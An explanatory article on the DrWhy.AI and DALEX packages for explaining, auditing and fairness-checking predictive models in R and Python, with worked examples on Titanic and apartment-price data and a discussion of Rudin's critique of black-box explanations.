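# DrWhy.AI: the MI².AI group's tools for exploring, explaining and checking machine learning models

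## What DrWhy.AI is and how its shared model wrapper works

DrWhy.AI is a collection of open-source packages for examining predictive models. A predictive model is a trained function that turns input values into a prediction, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The packages run in the programming languages R and Python. They come from MI².AI, a group of mathematicians and computer scientists at Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw. Przemysław Biecek, who trained in software engineering and mathematical statistics, formed the group in 2016, according to its page *The Team*.

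The packages address the common problem of models that predict well but are opaque even to the people who made them. A random forest, for example, averages the answers of many decision trees, and nobody can work out the reasons for a prediction by reading hundreds of trees. According to *DALEX* (Biecek, 2018), this opacity means that experts cannot compare the model with what they know of the subject, biases in the data go unnoticed, and performance may decay after release without anyone seeing why.

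In an example from the same paper, a linear model and a random forest trained to predict apartment prices had the same average squared error, so that measure alone gave no reason to choose between them. The forest's errors were mostly small, but a tenth of them were larger than the linear model's worst. The forest also captured a curved relation between price and year of construction, which the linear model did not.

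### From one package to a toolkit

Before DALEX, Biecek wrote breakDown, an R package that splits a single prediction into contributions from the input variables. DALEX reached CRAN, the main public archive of R packages, in February 2018 and provided one interface for that method and several by other researchers. The group then added smaller, specialised packages and named the collection DrWhy.AI. DALEX 1.0 followed in February 2020, and *dalex* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues, 2020) describes it as part of a complete redesign of the code, interface and charts. Code in old tutorials can therefore be out of date. For example, the 2018 paper uses `prediction_breakdown()` where current code uses `predict_parts()`.

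The Python version, dalex in lower case, came out in 2020. The group's earlier tools for Python models required users to install both R and Python. Wojciech Kretowicz and Hubert Baniecki rewrote all the algorithms in Python to remove that requirement, as Biecek explained in *XAI in Python with dalex*. In 2021 Biecek and the statistician Tomasz Burzykowski published *Explanatory Model Analysis*, a book that presents the methods with code and is free to read online.

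By then the group was aiming at one toolkit for a model's whole life. Biecek (2019), in *Model Development Process*, supplied the plan and called it the skeleton of DrWhy.AI. It adapts the Rational Unified Process, a method from software engineering in which each round of work builds on the documented results of the last. A project passes through four phases:

- In problem formulation, the team decides what to improve and how to measure it.
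- In crisp modelling, it builds a quick prototype to check that the client really wants this.
- In fine tuning, it builds many models and selects the best.
- In maintaining and decommissioning, it watches the released model and prepares for the day when performance drops too far.

The four phases combine the same five kinds of task in different proportions: data preparation, data understanding, model assembly, model audit and model delivery. The plan continues past deployment, which is the last phase of CRISP-DM, the best-known standard for data-mining projects.

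The software covers this plan unevenly. It is strong in the steps after training, and the group's own explanation tools start from a trained model. For data preparation, the group mostly recommends other people's packages.

The second part of the aim was a common grammar, so that the same few commands work for any model. Each command returns a table of numbers, which `plot` draws as a chart, and one chart can show results from several models. The group sorts the packages into four classes.

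| Class | Package | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Model adapters | DALEX | Wraps a model in the object that the other packages read |
| | DALEXtra | Does the same for models from scikit-learn, keras, H2O, mljar and mlr |
| Model-agnostic explainers | ingredients | Measures which variables matter and how predictions change with them |
| | iBreakDown | Splits one prediction into contributions; faster successor of breakDown |
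| | auditor | Examines errors and compares performance |
| Model-specific explainers | randomForestExplainer | Looks inside random forests |
| | EIX | Finds important variables and interactions in XGBoost and LightGBM models |
| Automated exploration | modelStudio | Produces an interactive dashboard |
| | modelDown | Produces a website that compares models |

"Model-agnostic" here means that a method needs only a model's inputs and outputs and ignores its internal structure.

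*Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) restates the aim on a larger scale. Wojciech Samek works on explainable AI in Berlin, and Biecek now also lists the Centre for Credible AI in Warsaw as an affiliation. The paper proposes a discipline that keeps one trained model fixed and varies the data around it, with four parts: verification, explanation, control and interface. This fits the way DALEX works, but the proposal goes beyond the DrWhy.AI packages. Most of its examples are foundation models, large models that serve as the base for many tasks, whereas DALEX is mainly a tool for models of tabular data. DrWhy.AI also has no real counterpart to control, the changing of a model's behaviour after training.

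### The explainer object

Modelling packages differ in small ways that break other software. One returns a plain list of probabilities, another hides the probabilities inside a larger object, and a third returns only the name of the predicted class. DALEX deals with this once, at the start. The user passes the model to `explain()` in R or `dx.Explainer` in Python and gets back an explainer, an object that holds the model together with everything needed to question it. (In the 2018 paper "explainer" also means an explanation method, which can confuse.) The main arguments are:

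- `model`, the trained model;
- `data`, a table of input variables without the target, the column that the model predicts;
- `y`, the true outcomes for the same rows;
- `predict_function`, which takes the model and new data and returns numbers;
- `label`, the name that will appear in charts.

In R, with the Titanic passenger data that comes with DALEX, a call looks like this:

```r
library(DALEX)
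library(ranger)

set.seed(1)
rows  <- sample(nrow(titanic_imputed), 1500)
train <- titanic_imputed[rows, ]
test  <- titanic_imputed[-rows, ]

forest <- ranger(as.factor(survived) ~ ., data = train,
                 probability = TRUE)

exp_forest <- explain(forest,
                      data  = subset(test, select = -survived),
                      y     = test$survived,
                      label = "random forest")
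```

The Python call has the same parts. Here the analyst has already divided the inputs `X` and outcomes `y` into training and test sets:

```python
import dalex as dx
from sklearn.ensemble import RandomForestClassifier

forest = RandomForestClassifier().fit(X_train, y_train)
explainer = dx.Explainer(forest, X_test, y_test,
                         label="random forest")

importance = explainer.model_parts()
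importance.result   # a table
importance.plot()   # a chart
```

In R, `explain()` requires only the model and tries to fill in the rest, as the source file *R/explain.R* shows. Without a label, it uses the last class name of the model object, so a logistic regression from R's `glm()` is labelled "lm". Without data, it tries to extract a table from the model. It also compares the length of `y` with the number of rows and looks for a prediction function that suits the model's class. It then identifies the task as regression, two-class classification or multi-class classification, partly by checking whether a trial prediction on two rows gives several columns.

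Next the function computes a prediction for every row and prints the minimum, mean and maximum of the predictions. It does the same for the residuals. In regression and two-class problems, a residual is the true outcome minus the prediction, y − ŷ. In multi-class problems, it is one minus the predicted probability of the true class. The explainer stores all of this in a simple list.

Later functions read from that list. For example, to measure permutation importance, a function shuffles one column of the stored data, calls the stored prediction function and checks how much the error against the stored `y` has risen. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so the same code works for a linear regression and a neural network. DALEXtra can also load an explainer that a Python user has saved to a file, and DALEX's R functions then work on it.

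### Mistakes in making an explainer

Most of the checks in R print a message without stopping the function. `explain()` prints the word WARNING in its ordinary output and still finishes with "A new explainer has been created!" Because these messages are printed lines and not R warnings, `warnings()` does not retrieve them, and `verbose = FALSE` hides them. The output is worth reading at least once for each model.

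DALEX shows no message when the target is left among the inputs. It once had a check for a column identical to `y`, but the developers disabled it. The examples in *R/explain.R* pass the whole `apartments` table, including the price column, although its instructions warn against this. Two signs of the mistake are a column count that is one too high and an importance chart that lists the target with an importance of zero, because the model never reads that column. Omitting `data` can cause the same problem, since the table that R extracts from a linear model is its training data, including the target.

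A model that returns classes instead of probabilities is easier to catch. The line for predicted values then shows "factor", a warning and the class names. But if the classes are the numbers 0 and 1, they pass as valid predictions, and the only clue is a minimum of exactly 0 and a maximum of exactly 1. Asking for probabilities when training or predicting, as `probability = TRUE` does above, fixes both cases.

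Outcomes coded as text trigger a warning that DALEX cannot calculate residuals or a loss. Converting them to numbers to fix this can give the wrong values. R stores categories as a type called a factor, and converting a two-level factor directly to numbers gives 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. `explain()` accepts any two numbers without a warning.

The documentation of tidysdm, an R package for modelling where species live, seems to contain a real case. The predictions run from 0.02 to 0.87, but the residuals run from 0.13 to 1.98, and none could exceed 1 if the outcomes were coded 0 and 1. The mean prediction (0.298) and the mean residual (1.452) add up to 1.75, which must be the mean of `y`. `y` would have that mean if a quarter of the 448 outcomes were coded 1 and the rest 2. The average prediction is also close to a quarter, so the codes are probably reversed too, with the predicted outcome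 coded 1 and the other coded 2. Error measures from an explainer with miscoded outcomes like these are meaningless.

Software cannot check whether the user has supplied the right data. A model usually performs better on its training data than on new cases, so measuring performance, residuals and permutation importance normally requires held-out data. DALEX's guidance on this has been inconsistent. RDocumentation's *explain* page for version 0.1.1 describes `data` as the data "used for fitting", while Biecek's paper of the same year refers to validation data.

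*Model Science*, by Biecek and Samek, offers a five-level scale for this choice. At level 1 the analyst evaluates a model on its training data, and at level 2 on a random held-out part of the same data. Level 3 uses data from another period, region or device. At levels 4 and 5 the analyst tests the model on cases designed to make it fail, with limited access to its internals at level 4 and full access at level 5. An explainer accepts data from any level. An analyst can easily check how much the choice matters by wrapping the same model twice, once with training data and once with held-out data, and giving each explainer its own label.

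### The dispute over explaining black boxes

The DALEX README describes two ways to make predictions understandable. One is to use models that are transparent by design, which it says often perform worse, and the other is to apply approximate explanation methods to any black box. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the second way for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, and disputes the claim that transparent models often perform worse.

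Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains. Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

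Rudin's second argument is that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box. If it matched the black box everywhere, the black box would be unnecessary, so any explanation must be wrong somewhere. It may also give the wrong reasons. For example, because age and criminal history correlate with race, a second model built to explain a risk score could imitate it by using race, even if the score itself never does.

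Rudin's criticism applies to some DALEX methods more than others. Rudin mostly has in mind a second model that imitates the first, such as the surrogate decision trees that dalex offers. A ceteris paribus profile instead shows how the original model's prediction for one case changes as one variable changes and the others stay fixed. Every point on the curve is the original model's output, so the curve does not misreport the model, although it is incomplete. Rudin would still rather call such results "summaries of predictions" than explanations, which seems fair.

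The group has partly taken Rudin's side. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, cite Rudin's argument and agree that a transparent model is the better choice in many applications. Their method, SAFE, which the R package rSAFE implements, uses a black box to build one:

1. Train a flexible model on the data.
2. For each numerical variable, calculate how the average prediction changes with it, and cut the variable into ranges where that curve shifts.
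3. For each categorical variable, merge the categories that lead to similar predictions.
4. Train a simple model, such as a logistic regression, on the new variables.

*SAFE ML* (Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the idea on simulated data in which the outcome depended on two thresholds in one variable and three groups among the 40 categories of another. Plain logistic regression classified 73.6% of cases correctly, the black box 96.0%, and the rebuilt regression 97.6%. However, the researchers tuned the method on the test data, so this early result overstates its accuracy.

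The more careful 2020 benchmark covers 30 datasets with ten splits each and measures performance by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of cases. The rebuilt models had far fewer parameters than the black boxes and no statistically significant loss of AUC overall. On one split of a German credit dataset, SAFE cut a logistic regression from 49 parameters to 25, while its AUC went from 0.78 to 0.79, the same as the black box's. The resulting model is easy to read. Compared with a loan of under 12 months, a loan of 12 to 30 months adds 0.58 to the predicted log-odds, and a loan of over 30 months adds 1.11.

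SAFE did badly on some datasets, which the overall result obscures. On a tic-tac-toe dataset, plain logistic regression scored 1.00, while the versions that SAFE rebuilt scored between 0.74 and 0.82. On the artificial problem monks-problems-1, AUC fell from 1.00 for the black box to 0.71. SAFE treats variables one at a time, so it loses patterns that depend on a combination of them. Gosiewska and Biecek leave such interactions to future work. Any comparison that uses rSAFE should therefore include both the plain model and the black box.

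The R package xspliner does something similar with smooth curves. It approximates the black box's average response to a variable with a spline (a chain of polynomial pieces), then uses the spline in a linear model in place of the raw variable. In a house-price example, writing `xs(nox)` in the model formula replaces the air-pollution variable `nox` with a curve derived from a random forest. The developers suggest that the new model can also serve as an explanation of the black box if the two perform about equally well. Rudin objects to this step because two models can perform alike for different reasons. Using the new model instead of the black box avoids this problem.

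Biecek and Samek (2024) later gave a more combative reply in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, which divides explainable AI (XAI) into two cultures. BLUE XAI produces explanations for the people a model affects, such as patients or bank customers, and is concerned with trust, ethics and law. RED XAI produces them for developers and auditors who want to find faults in a model or learn from it. They name DALEX as a possible basis for RED tools for tabular data. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) is among the papers that have adopted the division.

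On this view, Rudin's criticism applies only to BLUE explanations, which can make a bad model seem credible. Biecek and Samek want RED methods used on every model, especially in high-stakes decisions. They also deny that models divide neatly into interpretable ones and black boxes, since a linear model or a tree with as few as ten parameters can be hard to analyse. This is their best point, because a transparent model can still be wrong or biased, and somebody has to check it.

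But this reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because Rudin's paper explicitly covers troubleshooting as well as high-stakes decisions. She warns that a poor explanation leaves a developer with two models to debug instead of one. In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek themselves cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, who found that even data scientists often misinterpreted the output of interpretability tools and became overconfident in the models.

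## Explaining a whole model and a single prediction

DALEX has functions for explaining a model's behaviour over a whole dataset and others for explaining its prediction for one case. Each function takes an explainer and uses a smaller package for most of the calculation (Biecek, Maksymiuk and Baniecki, in the DALEX manual, *moDel Agnostic Language for Exploration and eXplanation*).

| Question | Method | Function | Package |
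|---|---|---|---|
| Which variables does the model need to predict well? | Permutation importance | `model_parts()` | ingredients |
| How does the average prediction change with a variable? | Partial dependence, accumulated local effects | `model_profile()` | ingredients |
| How much did each variable contribute to this prediction? | Break-down attributions, Shapley values | `predict_parts()` | iBreakDown |
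| How would this prediction change if one variable changed? | Ceteris paribus profile | `predict_profile()` | ingredients |
| Which variables could move this prediction most? | Average deviation of the profile | `local_variable_importance()` | vivo |

With the explainer `exp_forest` from the previous section, the calls look like this:

```r
passenger <- exp_forest$data[1, ]

model_parts(exp_forest, B = 10, N = NULL)    # 10 shuffles, all rows
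model_profile(exp_forest, variables = "age", type = "accumulated")
predict_parts(exp_forest, passenger, type = "break_down_interactions")
predict_parts(exp_forest, passenger, type = "shap", B = 25)
predict_profile(exp_forest, passenger)
```

A small model shows how the methods differ. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, where each variable is independently 0 or 1 with probability ½, and let the true outcome equal f. The prediction is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other three cases, so the mean prediction is 0.25.

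### Permutation importance

With L as the loss, or error measure, the formula for permutation importance is:

importance of xⱼ = L(y, f(data with column j shuffled)) − L(y, f(data))

The example model makes no errors on the original data. Shuffling x₁ changes a prediction only if x₂ is 1 and x₁ receives a different value. Half the rows have x₂ equal to 1, and x₁ changes in half of those, so a quarter of the predictions are wrong. Each error has size 1, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. Shuffling x₂ gives the same result. For regression, `model_parts()` uses root mean squared error by default, which gives 0.5.

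By default, the function's table shows the loss after shuffling rather than the increase in loss. In the chapter *Variable's Importance* from an online draft of *Explanatory Model Analysis*, a random forest for apartment prices has a loss of 796.0 on the original data and 875.2 after the surface area is shuffled, so the importance of surface area is 79.2. Setting `type = "difference"` makes the table show this increase instead.

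*Model Interpretation*, a chapter of the handbook for the R package mlr3, points out that the choice between training and held-out data matters less for profiles and Shapley values than for permutation importance, because profiles and Shapley values use only predictions.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Partial dependence is the average prediction when every row receives the same value z of one variable:

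PDⱼ(z) = average over all rows of f(row with xⱼ = z)

In the example, the curve for x₁ rises from 0 at x₁ = 0 to 0.5 at x₁ = 1. It is the average of a flat line at 0 for rows with x₂ = 0 and a line rising from 0 to 1 for rows with x₂ = 1.

Accumulated local effects use only small changes from values that really occur. The method works in four steps:

1. Cut the variable's range into intervals.
2. In each interval, take the rows whose own value lies there and move that value from the lower edge to the upper edge.
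3. Average the resulting changes in the prediction.
4. Add up these averages from left to right, and shift the whole curve by a constant.

Moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 0.5 on average, so here the result agrees with partial dependence. The two can differ when variables are correlated.

### Break-down attributions and Shapley values

A break-down attribution starts from the mean prediction and fixes the variables one at a time. To fix a variable, the software writes the case's value into that column for every row. The variable's contribution is the resulting change in the average prediction:

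contribution of xⱼ = average prediction with xⱼ and all earlier variables fixed − average prediction with only the earlier variables fixed

For the case (1, 1), fixing x₁ first raises the average prediction from 0.25 to 0.50, a contribution of +0.25. Fixing x₂ then raises it to 1, a contribution of +0.50. Fixing x₂ first swaps the two contributions. In either order, they add up to 0.75, the difference between the prediction and the mean.

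The order matters because the variables interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the other. The size of the interaction between two variables is their joint effect minus their separate effects, here 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. iBreakDown can calculate this for every pair, rank pairs and single variables together by absolute size, and build the explanation from the top of the list. A pair then gets one bar, which shows its joint contribution (0.75 here) rather than the interaction alone.

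The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging a variable's contribution over all of them. Here it is (0.25 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.375 for each variable. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides the gains of a group among its members. It has several attractive properties:

- Variables that play the same role get the same value.
- A variable that never affects the prediction gets zero.
- The values add up to the prediction minus the mean.

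Seven variables already have 5,040 orders, so `type = "shap"` averages over a random sample of 25 by default.

In July 2025 DALEX added another way to estimate Shapley values, kernel SHAP, with the function `predict_parts_kernel_shap()`, which uses the R package kernelshap. Kernel SHAP calculates the average prediction for many subsets of fixed variables, then fits a weighted linear regression to these averages. The regression coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. Kernel SHAP estimates the same quantity as before, so it doesn't change how interactions are handled.

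### Ceteris paribus profiles and vivo's score

A ceteris paribus profile is the simplest of these tools:

CPⱼ(z) = f(case with xⱼ = z)

For (1, 1), the profile of x₁ is 0 at x₁ = 0 and 1 at x₁ = 1. A model with many variables produces many such curves, so an analyst needs a way to decide which to look at first.

The R package vivo, which Anna Kozak wrote for a master's thesis, ranks them by how far each curve strays from the actual prediction. For x₁ the distances are 1 and 0, so the score is 0.5. Kozak, in *Variable importance via oscillations*, lists three settings. Each has two values, which makes eight variants:

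- `absolute_deviation` chooses between the mean absolute distance and the root of the mean squared distance.
- `point` measures distance from the prediction or from the profile's own average.
- `density` decides whether common values of the variable count for more than rare ones.

DALEX offers two similar scores of its own through `predict_parts()`, with the types `oscillations_uni` and `oscillations_emp`.

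These scores measure something different from attributions, and they don't add up to the prediction. For the case (0, 0), both variables have a score of 0, because changing either one alone leaves the prediction at 0. But their Shapley values are both −0.125, because the prediction is below the mean.

### A boy on the Titanic

Biecek and Burzykowski (2021), in *Explanatory Model Analysis*, apply the methods to a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic. One of their cases is "Johnny D", an 8-year-old boy in first class with no family aboard and a ticket that cost 72 pounds. The model gives him a 42.2% chance of survival, against a mean prediction of 23.5%. Three methods divide the difference of 0.187 as follows:

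| Variable | Break-down | Break-down with interactions | Shapley value (25 orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 8 | +0.270 | +0.270 | +0.253 |
| First class | +0.086 | +0.039 (with fare) | +0.025 |
| Fare 72 | −0.046 | (with class) | +0.014 |
| Male | −0.083 | −0.083 | −0.094 |
| Embarked at Southampton | −0.003 | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| No siblings or spouse aboard | −0.006 | −0.006 | +0.003 |
| No parents or children aboard | −0.030 | −0.030 | −0.010 |

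In all three, his age helped most and being male hurt, but the effect of the fare differs, even in whether it helped. *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, a chapter in the book's online draft, explains why. Taken alone, first class raises the average prediction by 0.185 and the fare raises it by 0.143, but together they raise it by only 0.098. A fare of 72 was high for the ship as a whole but below the median for first class, so combined with first class it indicates a cheaper ticket. The chapter on Shapley values, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, therefore advises caution with the separate values for fare and class.

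The interaction version can show each variable only once. Its chart leaves out the next largest interaction, between fare and age (−0.164), because both variables are already in use.

The book's main example for ceteris paribus profiles is Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class with a predicted 24.6% chance of survival. According to *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, the prediction would be 5.4% in second class and 10.0% in third. In *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, gender has the highest score for Henry (0.337), followed by the number of siblings or spouses aboard (0.169) and age (0.167). The number of siblings or spouses ranks second when rare large families get the same weight as people travelling alone, but it is relatively less important when the weights follow the actual passengers.

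### The case against additive explanations

In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) argue that one number per variable cannot describe a model with interactions. Their example is a random forest with three inputs, which gives a 2-year-old boy in second class a 96.4% chance of surviving the Titanic. They compare SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, with two break-downs and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the forest's behaviour near the case.

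| Variable | LIME | SHAP | Break-down: sex, class, age | Break-down: sex, age, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | +0.41 | +0.81 | +0.27 |
| Sex | +0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Class | −0.03 | +0.24 | −0.07 | +0.48 |

LIME's values are on a different scale, but the signs also conflict. The break-downs show that class is difficult because its effect depends on age. Men in second class generally had a poor chance of survival, but 11 of the 12 boys survived, compared with 13 of 166 adult men. With interactions switched on, iBreakDown gives age and class a joint contribution of +0.535.

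This is more informative, but it still depends on order. The contributions must still add up to about 0.556, which leaves roughly +0.02 for sex, compared with −0.19 in both ordinary break-downs. An analyst who reads only the new chart would conclude that being male hardly mattered.

Gosiewska and Biecek also tested how common the problem is. They trained four models on each of 28 datasets and explained 50 cases per model, for a total of 5,600 explanations. The paper's text says about 71% of these had at least one interaction, but the counts in its tables add up to 2,036, or 36%. The share was 51% for random forests and between 33% and 46% for boosted trees that allow interactions.

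The method also found interactions in 15% of explanations of boosted models that the paper treats as additive. The paper attributes these interactions to correlations in the data, but correlations cannot be the cause if the algorithm works as published, because overwriting columns in a truly additive model always gives an interaction of zero. A more likely cause is that such classifiers are additive in log-odds, while the explanations probably used probabilities. An analyst can avoid this problem by giving the explainer a `predict_function` that returns log-odds.

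### Choosing the settings

By default, a break-down puts the variables with the largest separate effects first. This makes a short, readable chart, since people usually want to know about a few variables. However, two cases can get different orders, which makes their contributions hard to compare. Passing the same `order` for both makes them easier to compare.

Shapley values suit comparisons across many cases, because they treat all variables alike and don't require the user to choose an order. Break-down with interactions is better for a close look at one case. It is sensible to start with Shapley values and keep the box plots that DALEX draws over them, which show how each contribution varies between orders. For Henry, first class contributes between +0.121 and +0.232 in every sampled order, so its direction is clear. His fare contributes between −0.032 and +0.070, so its average of +0.002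 is not very informative. When a range crosses zero, break-down with interactions is worth running. Sampling more orders makes the average more stable but does not narrow the range, which reflects the model's interactions.

More shuffles make permutation importance more stable too. In the Titanic example, two minor variables swapped ranks when the number of shuffles went from one to ten. The number of rows also matters. By default, `model_parts()` samples 1,000 rows and `model_profile()` only 100. A sample of 100 would include about four of the 81 boys on the Titanic, although class mattered most for boys. Setting `N = NULL` uses all rows, which is better unless the model is slow.

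### How results can mislead

**Correlated variables.** Most of these methods change one variable but not the others that normally change with it, which can create cases that never occur. For example, one of Henry's ceteris paribus values is the prediction for a deck crew member who paid a 25-pound fare.

Suppose that x₁ always equals x₂ in the small example, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. Shuffling x₁ still raises the mean squared error to 0.25, but all of the error comes from the impossible case (0, 1). On real cases, the model now gives the same predictions as a simpler one, f = x₁. Yet the simpler model has importances of 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while the original has 0.25 for each. The importances differ only because the models give different predictions for impossible cases. People can also manipulate such explanations, for instance by building a model that behaves differently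 on unrealistic cases.

Attributions have the same problem. The published formulas average the model's predictions over cases that really have x₁ = 1, which would give 1 here. The algorithm instead sets x₁ to 1 in every case and gets 0.5.

One remedy is to shuffle correlated variables together, using the `variable_groups` argument of `model_parts()`. The pair then has an importance of 0.5 in both models. For profiles, the analyst can compare partial dependence with accumulated local effects. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* makes this comparison for f = (x₁ + 1) · x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and range from −1 to 1. Partial dependence for x₁ is flat at zero, which wrongly suggests that x₁ has no effect. At x₁ = z, the accumulated curve is (z² − 1)/2 plus a constant, so it falls and then rises. If the two curves are parallel, as they were for surface area in the chapter's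 apartment data, the variable's effect probably does not depend on the other variables.

**Averages that hide opposite effects.** Opposite effects can cancel out and flatten a partial dependence curve even when the variables are uncorrelated. If x₂ is −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, raising x₁ lowers half the predictions and raises the other half, so the average stays at zero. The permutation importance of x₁ is still 0.5, so a flat curve for an important variable is a warning that the average may be hiding opposite effects. `plot(..., geom = "profiles")` shows the individual curves behind the average. In `model_profile()`, `groups` gives a separate average for each category of another variable, and `k` sorts the curves into clusters of similar shape.

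Variable rankings computed from few rows are unstable, and break-down with interactions has no significance test to separate a real interaction from noise. A negative importance can be a sign of an unreliable ranking. In the apartment example, shuffling the district lowered the error of a support vector machine from 984.9 to 950.5, although the chapter's text calls district the most important variable in all three of its models. Repeating the calculation with other random seeds shows how much the result depends on the sampling. If the dataset is small, repeating it on different held-out samples is a better test.

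All of these methods describe the model, which may rely on a variable that is only correlated with the real cause. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* gives the example of a model that predicts the survival of lung-cancer patients from their treatment. A profile shows how the prediction changes with the treatment, but only a causal model can show how survival would change. Before acting on such a result, an analyst needs an experiment or a defensible causal analysis.

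## Checking, comparing and reporting on models

The methods in the previous section show how a model uses its inputs, but most of them don't check whether its predictions are right. The R package auditor does this by comparing predictions with true outcomes. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) adapted many of its plots from linear regression, where statisticians routinely examine residuals, to work for any model that returns a number.

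### Examining residuals

auditor takes an explainer and makes a table of its residuals, from which most plots start:

```r
library(auditor)

res <- model_residual(exp_forest)
plot_residual(res, variable = "_y_hat_")   # errors against predictions
score_mae(exp_forest)                      # mean absolute error
```

As the apartment-price models showed, one error measure is rarely enough to choose between models. Suppose that two models make the following errors on the same four cases:

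| | Errors +2, −2, +2, −2 | Errors 0, 0, 0, +4 |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 2 | 2 |
| Mean absolute error | 2 | 1 |
| Mean error | 0 | 1 |
| Share of errors no larger than 1 | 0% | 75% |
| Share of errors no larger than 3 | 100% | 75% |

Squaring makes one error of 4 count as much as four errors of 2, so the root mean squared errors are equal. The first model is better if a large error does serious harm, and the second is better if only very accurate predictions are useful. auditor plots the shares in the last two rows for every possible limit, as a regression error characteristic (REC) curve.

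The main plots and scores answer these questions:

| Question | Plot or score | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Do errors follow a trend? | Residual plot | A slope, a curve or separate clusters |
| Do neighbouring cases have related errors? | Autocorrelation plot, Durbin–Watson score | A pattern in the plot, or a score far from 2 |
| Do errors grow with the prediction? | Scale-location plot, Peak score | A slope, or a score near 1 |
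| Are errors in both directions balanced? | Two-sided cumulative plot | One side much longer or higher |
| Which cases influence the model most? | Cook's distance | A few values far above the rest |
| Which model is best on several measures? | Model ranking plot | Different winners on different measures |

The Durbin–Watson score is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring residuals, divided by the sum of squared residuals. Neighbouring residuals are those next to each other after sorting by the prediction or by one variable. The score runs from 0 to 4. The residuals +2, −2, +2, −2 alternate in sign, so each squared difference is 16 and the score is (16 + 16 + 16) / 16 = 3.

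The Peak score is the share of residuals whose absolute value is at least as large as that of every residual before them. It stays low when errors shrink from left to right, so it is safer to rely on the plot.

In a two-class problem, every residual is either 1 − p or −p, where p is the predicted probability. The residual plot therefore always shows two sloping lines, which do not indicate a fault in the model.

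Cook's distance measures how much a model's predictions change when one row is left out of training. Linear models have a shortcut formula, but for other models auditor has to retrain the model once per row, so 2,000 rows require 2,000 retrainings.

The ranking plot divides the lowest score among the models by each model's score, so the best model gets 1. This makes sense only for measures where lower is better, so it doesn't suit the Durbin–Watson score, where 2 is ideal.

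### An audit with two planted outliers

Gosiewska and Biecek demonstrate the package on 2,000 artificial cases. They generated 1,998 of the outcomes from a formula with some random noise and added the other two by hand, with values of 92 and 98 where the formula would give about 10 and 18. They then trained a linear regression, a random forest and a support vector machine.

The forest had the lowest mean squared error, while the support vector machine had the lowest mean absolute error. The outliers can explain this difference. A model that followed the formula exactly would miss each outlier by about 80, which would add 6.5 to its mean squared error but only 0.08 to its mean absolute error.

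The residual plot showed the two cases far from all the others. After the researchers removed them and retrained the models, the support vector machine performed best overall.

The residuals also showed a fault in the linear model. When plotted against the variable X1, they formed three groups, one for each value of X4. The formula multiplies X1 by X4, which a linear model cannot represent without an interaction term.

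However, the audit used the training data throughout. The forest's squared error was probably low because it had been trained on the outliers, and the final ranking may not hold for new cases. With real data, an analyst should also find out why a case is unusual before deleting it, since the data may be correct.

### Checking fairness between groups

A model can be accurate overall and still work worse for one group of people. The R package fairmodels checks for this, and the Python package dalex has had a similar module since October 2020, according to its changelog on PyPI. In *fairmodels*, Wiśniewski and Biecek (2021) compare five measures between groups. They assume that an outcome of 1 is favourable, such as a good credit rating, and that the model predicts 1 when its estimated probability of that outcome is at least 0.5.

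| Measure | What the check compares |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of people who get a favourable prediction |
| Equal opportunity | The true positive rate: the share of favourable predictions among people whose true outcome is favourable |
| Predictive equality | The false positive rate: the share of favourable predictions among people whose true outcome is unfavourable |
| Predictive parity | The share of favourable predictions that are correct |
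| Accuracy equality | The share of all predictions that are correct |

The user names one group as privileged, and the package divides every other group's value by the privileged group's value. By default, the ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25 (1/0.8). Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of the women who would repay a loan and 80% of the men who would. With men as the privileged group, the ratio of true positive rates is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, so the model fails the equal opportunity check.

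For a credit model in an explainer called `exp_credit`, the check in R is:

```r
library(fairmodels)

check <- fairness_check(exp_credit, protected = sex,
                        privileged = "male", epsilon = 0.8)
print(check)
plot(check)
```

In Python it is:

```python
fairness = explainer.model_fairness(protected=sex, privileged="male")
fairness.fairness_check(epsilon=0.8)
fairness.plot()
```

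Here `sex` lists the group of each person in the explainer's data, in the same order. It doesn't have to be one of the model's inputs, which is useful because a model can pick up group differences through other variables, such as postcode.

The limit of 0.8 comes from the "four-fifths rule" in the 1978 US hiring guidelines. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule therefore concerns only statistical parity, and the package applies it to the other four measures by its own convention.

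A model can also pass the ratio test when its error rates differ widely between groups. True positive rates of 0.80 and 0.95 give a ratio of 0.84, which passes, but the model wrongly turns down 20% of qualified people in one group and 5% in the other.

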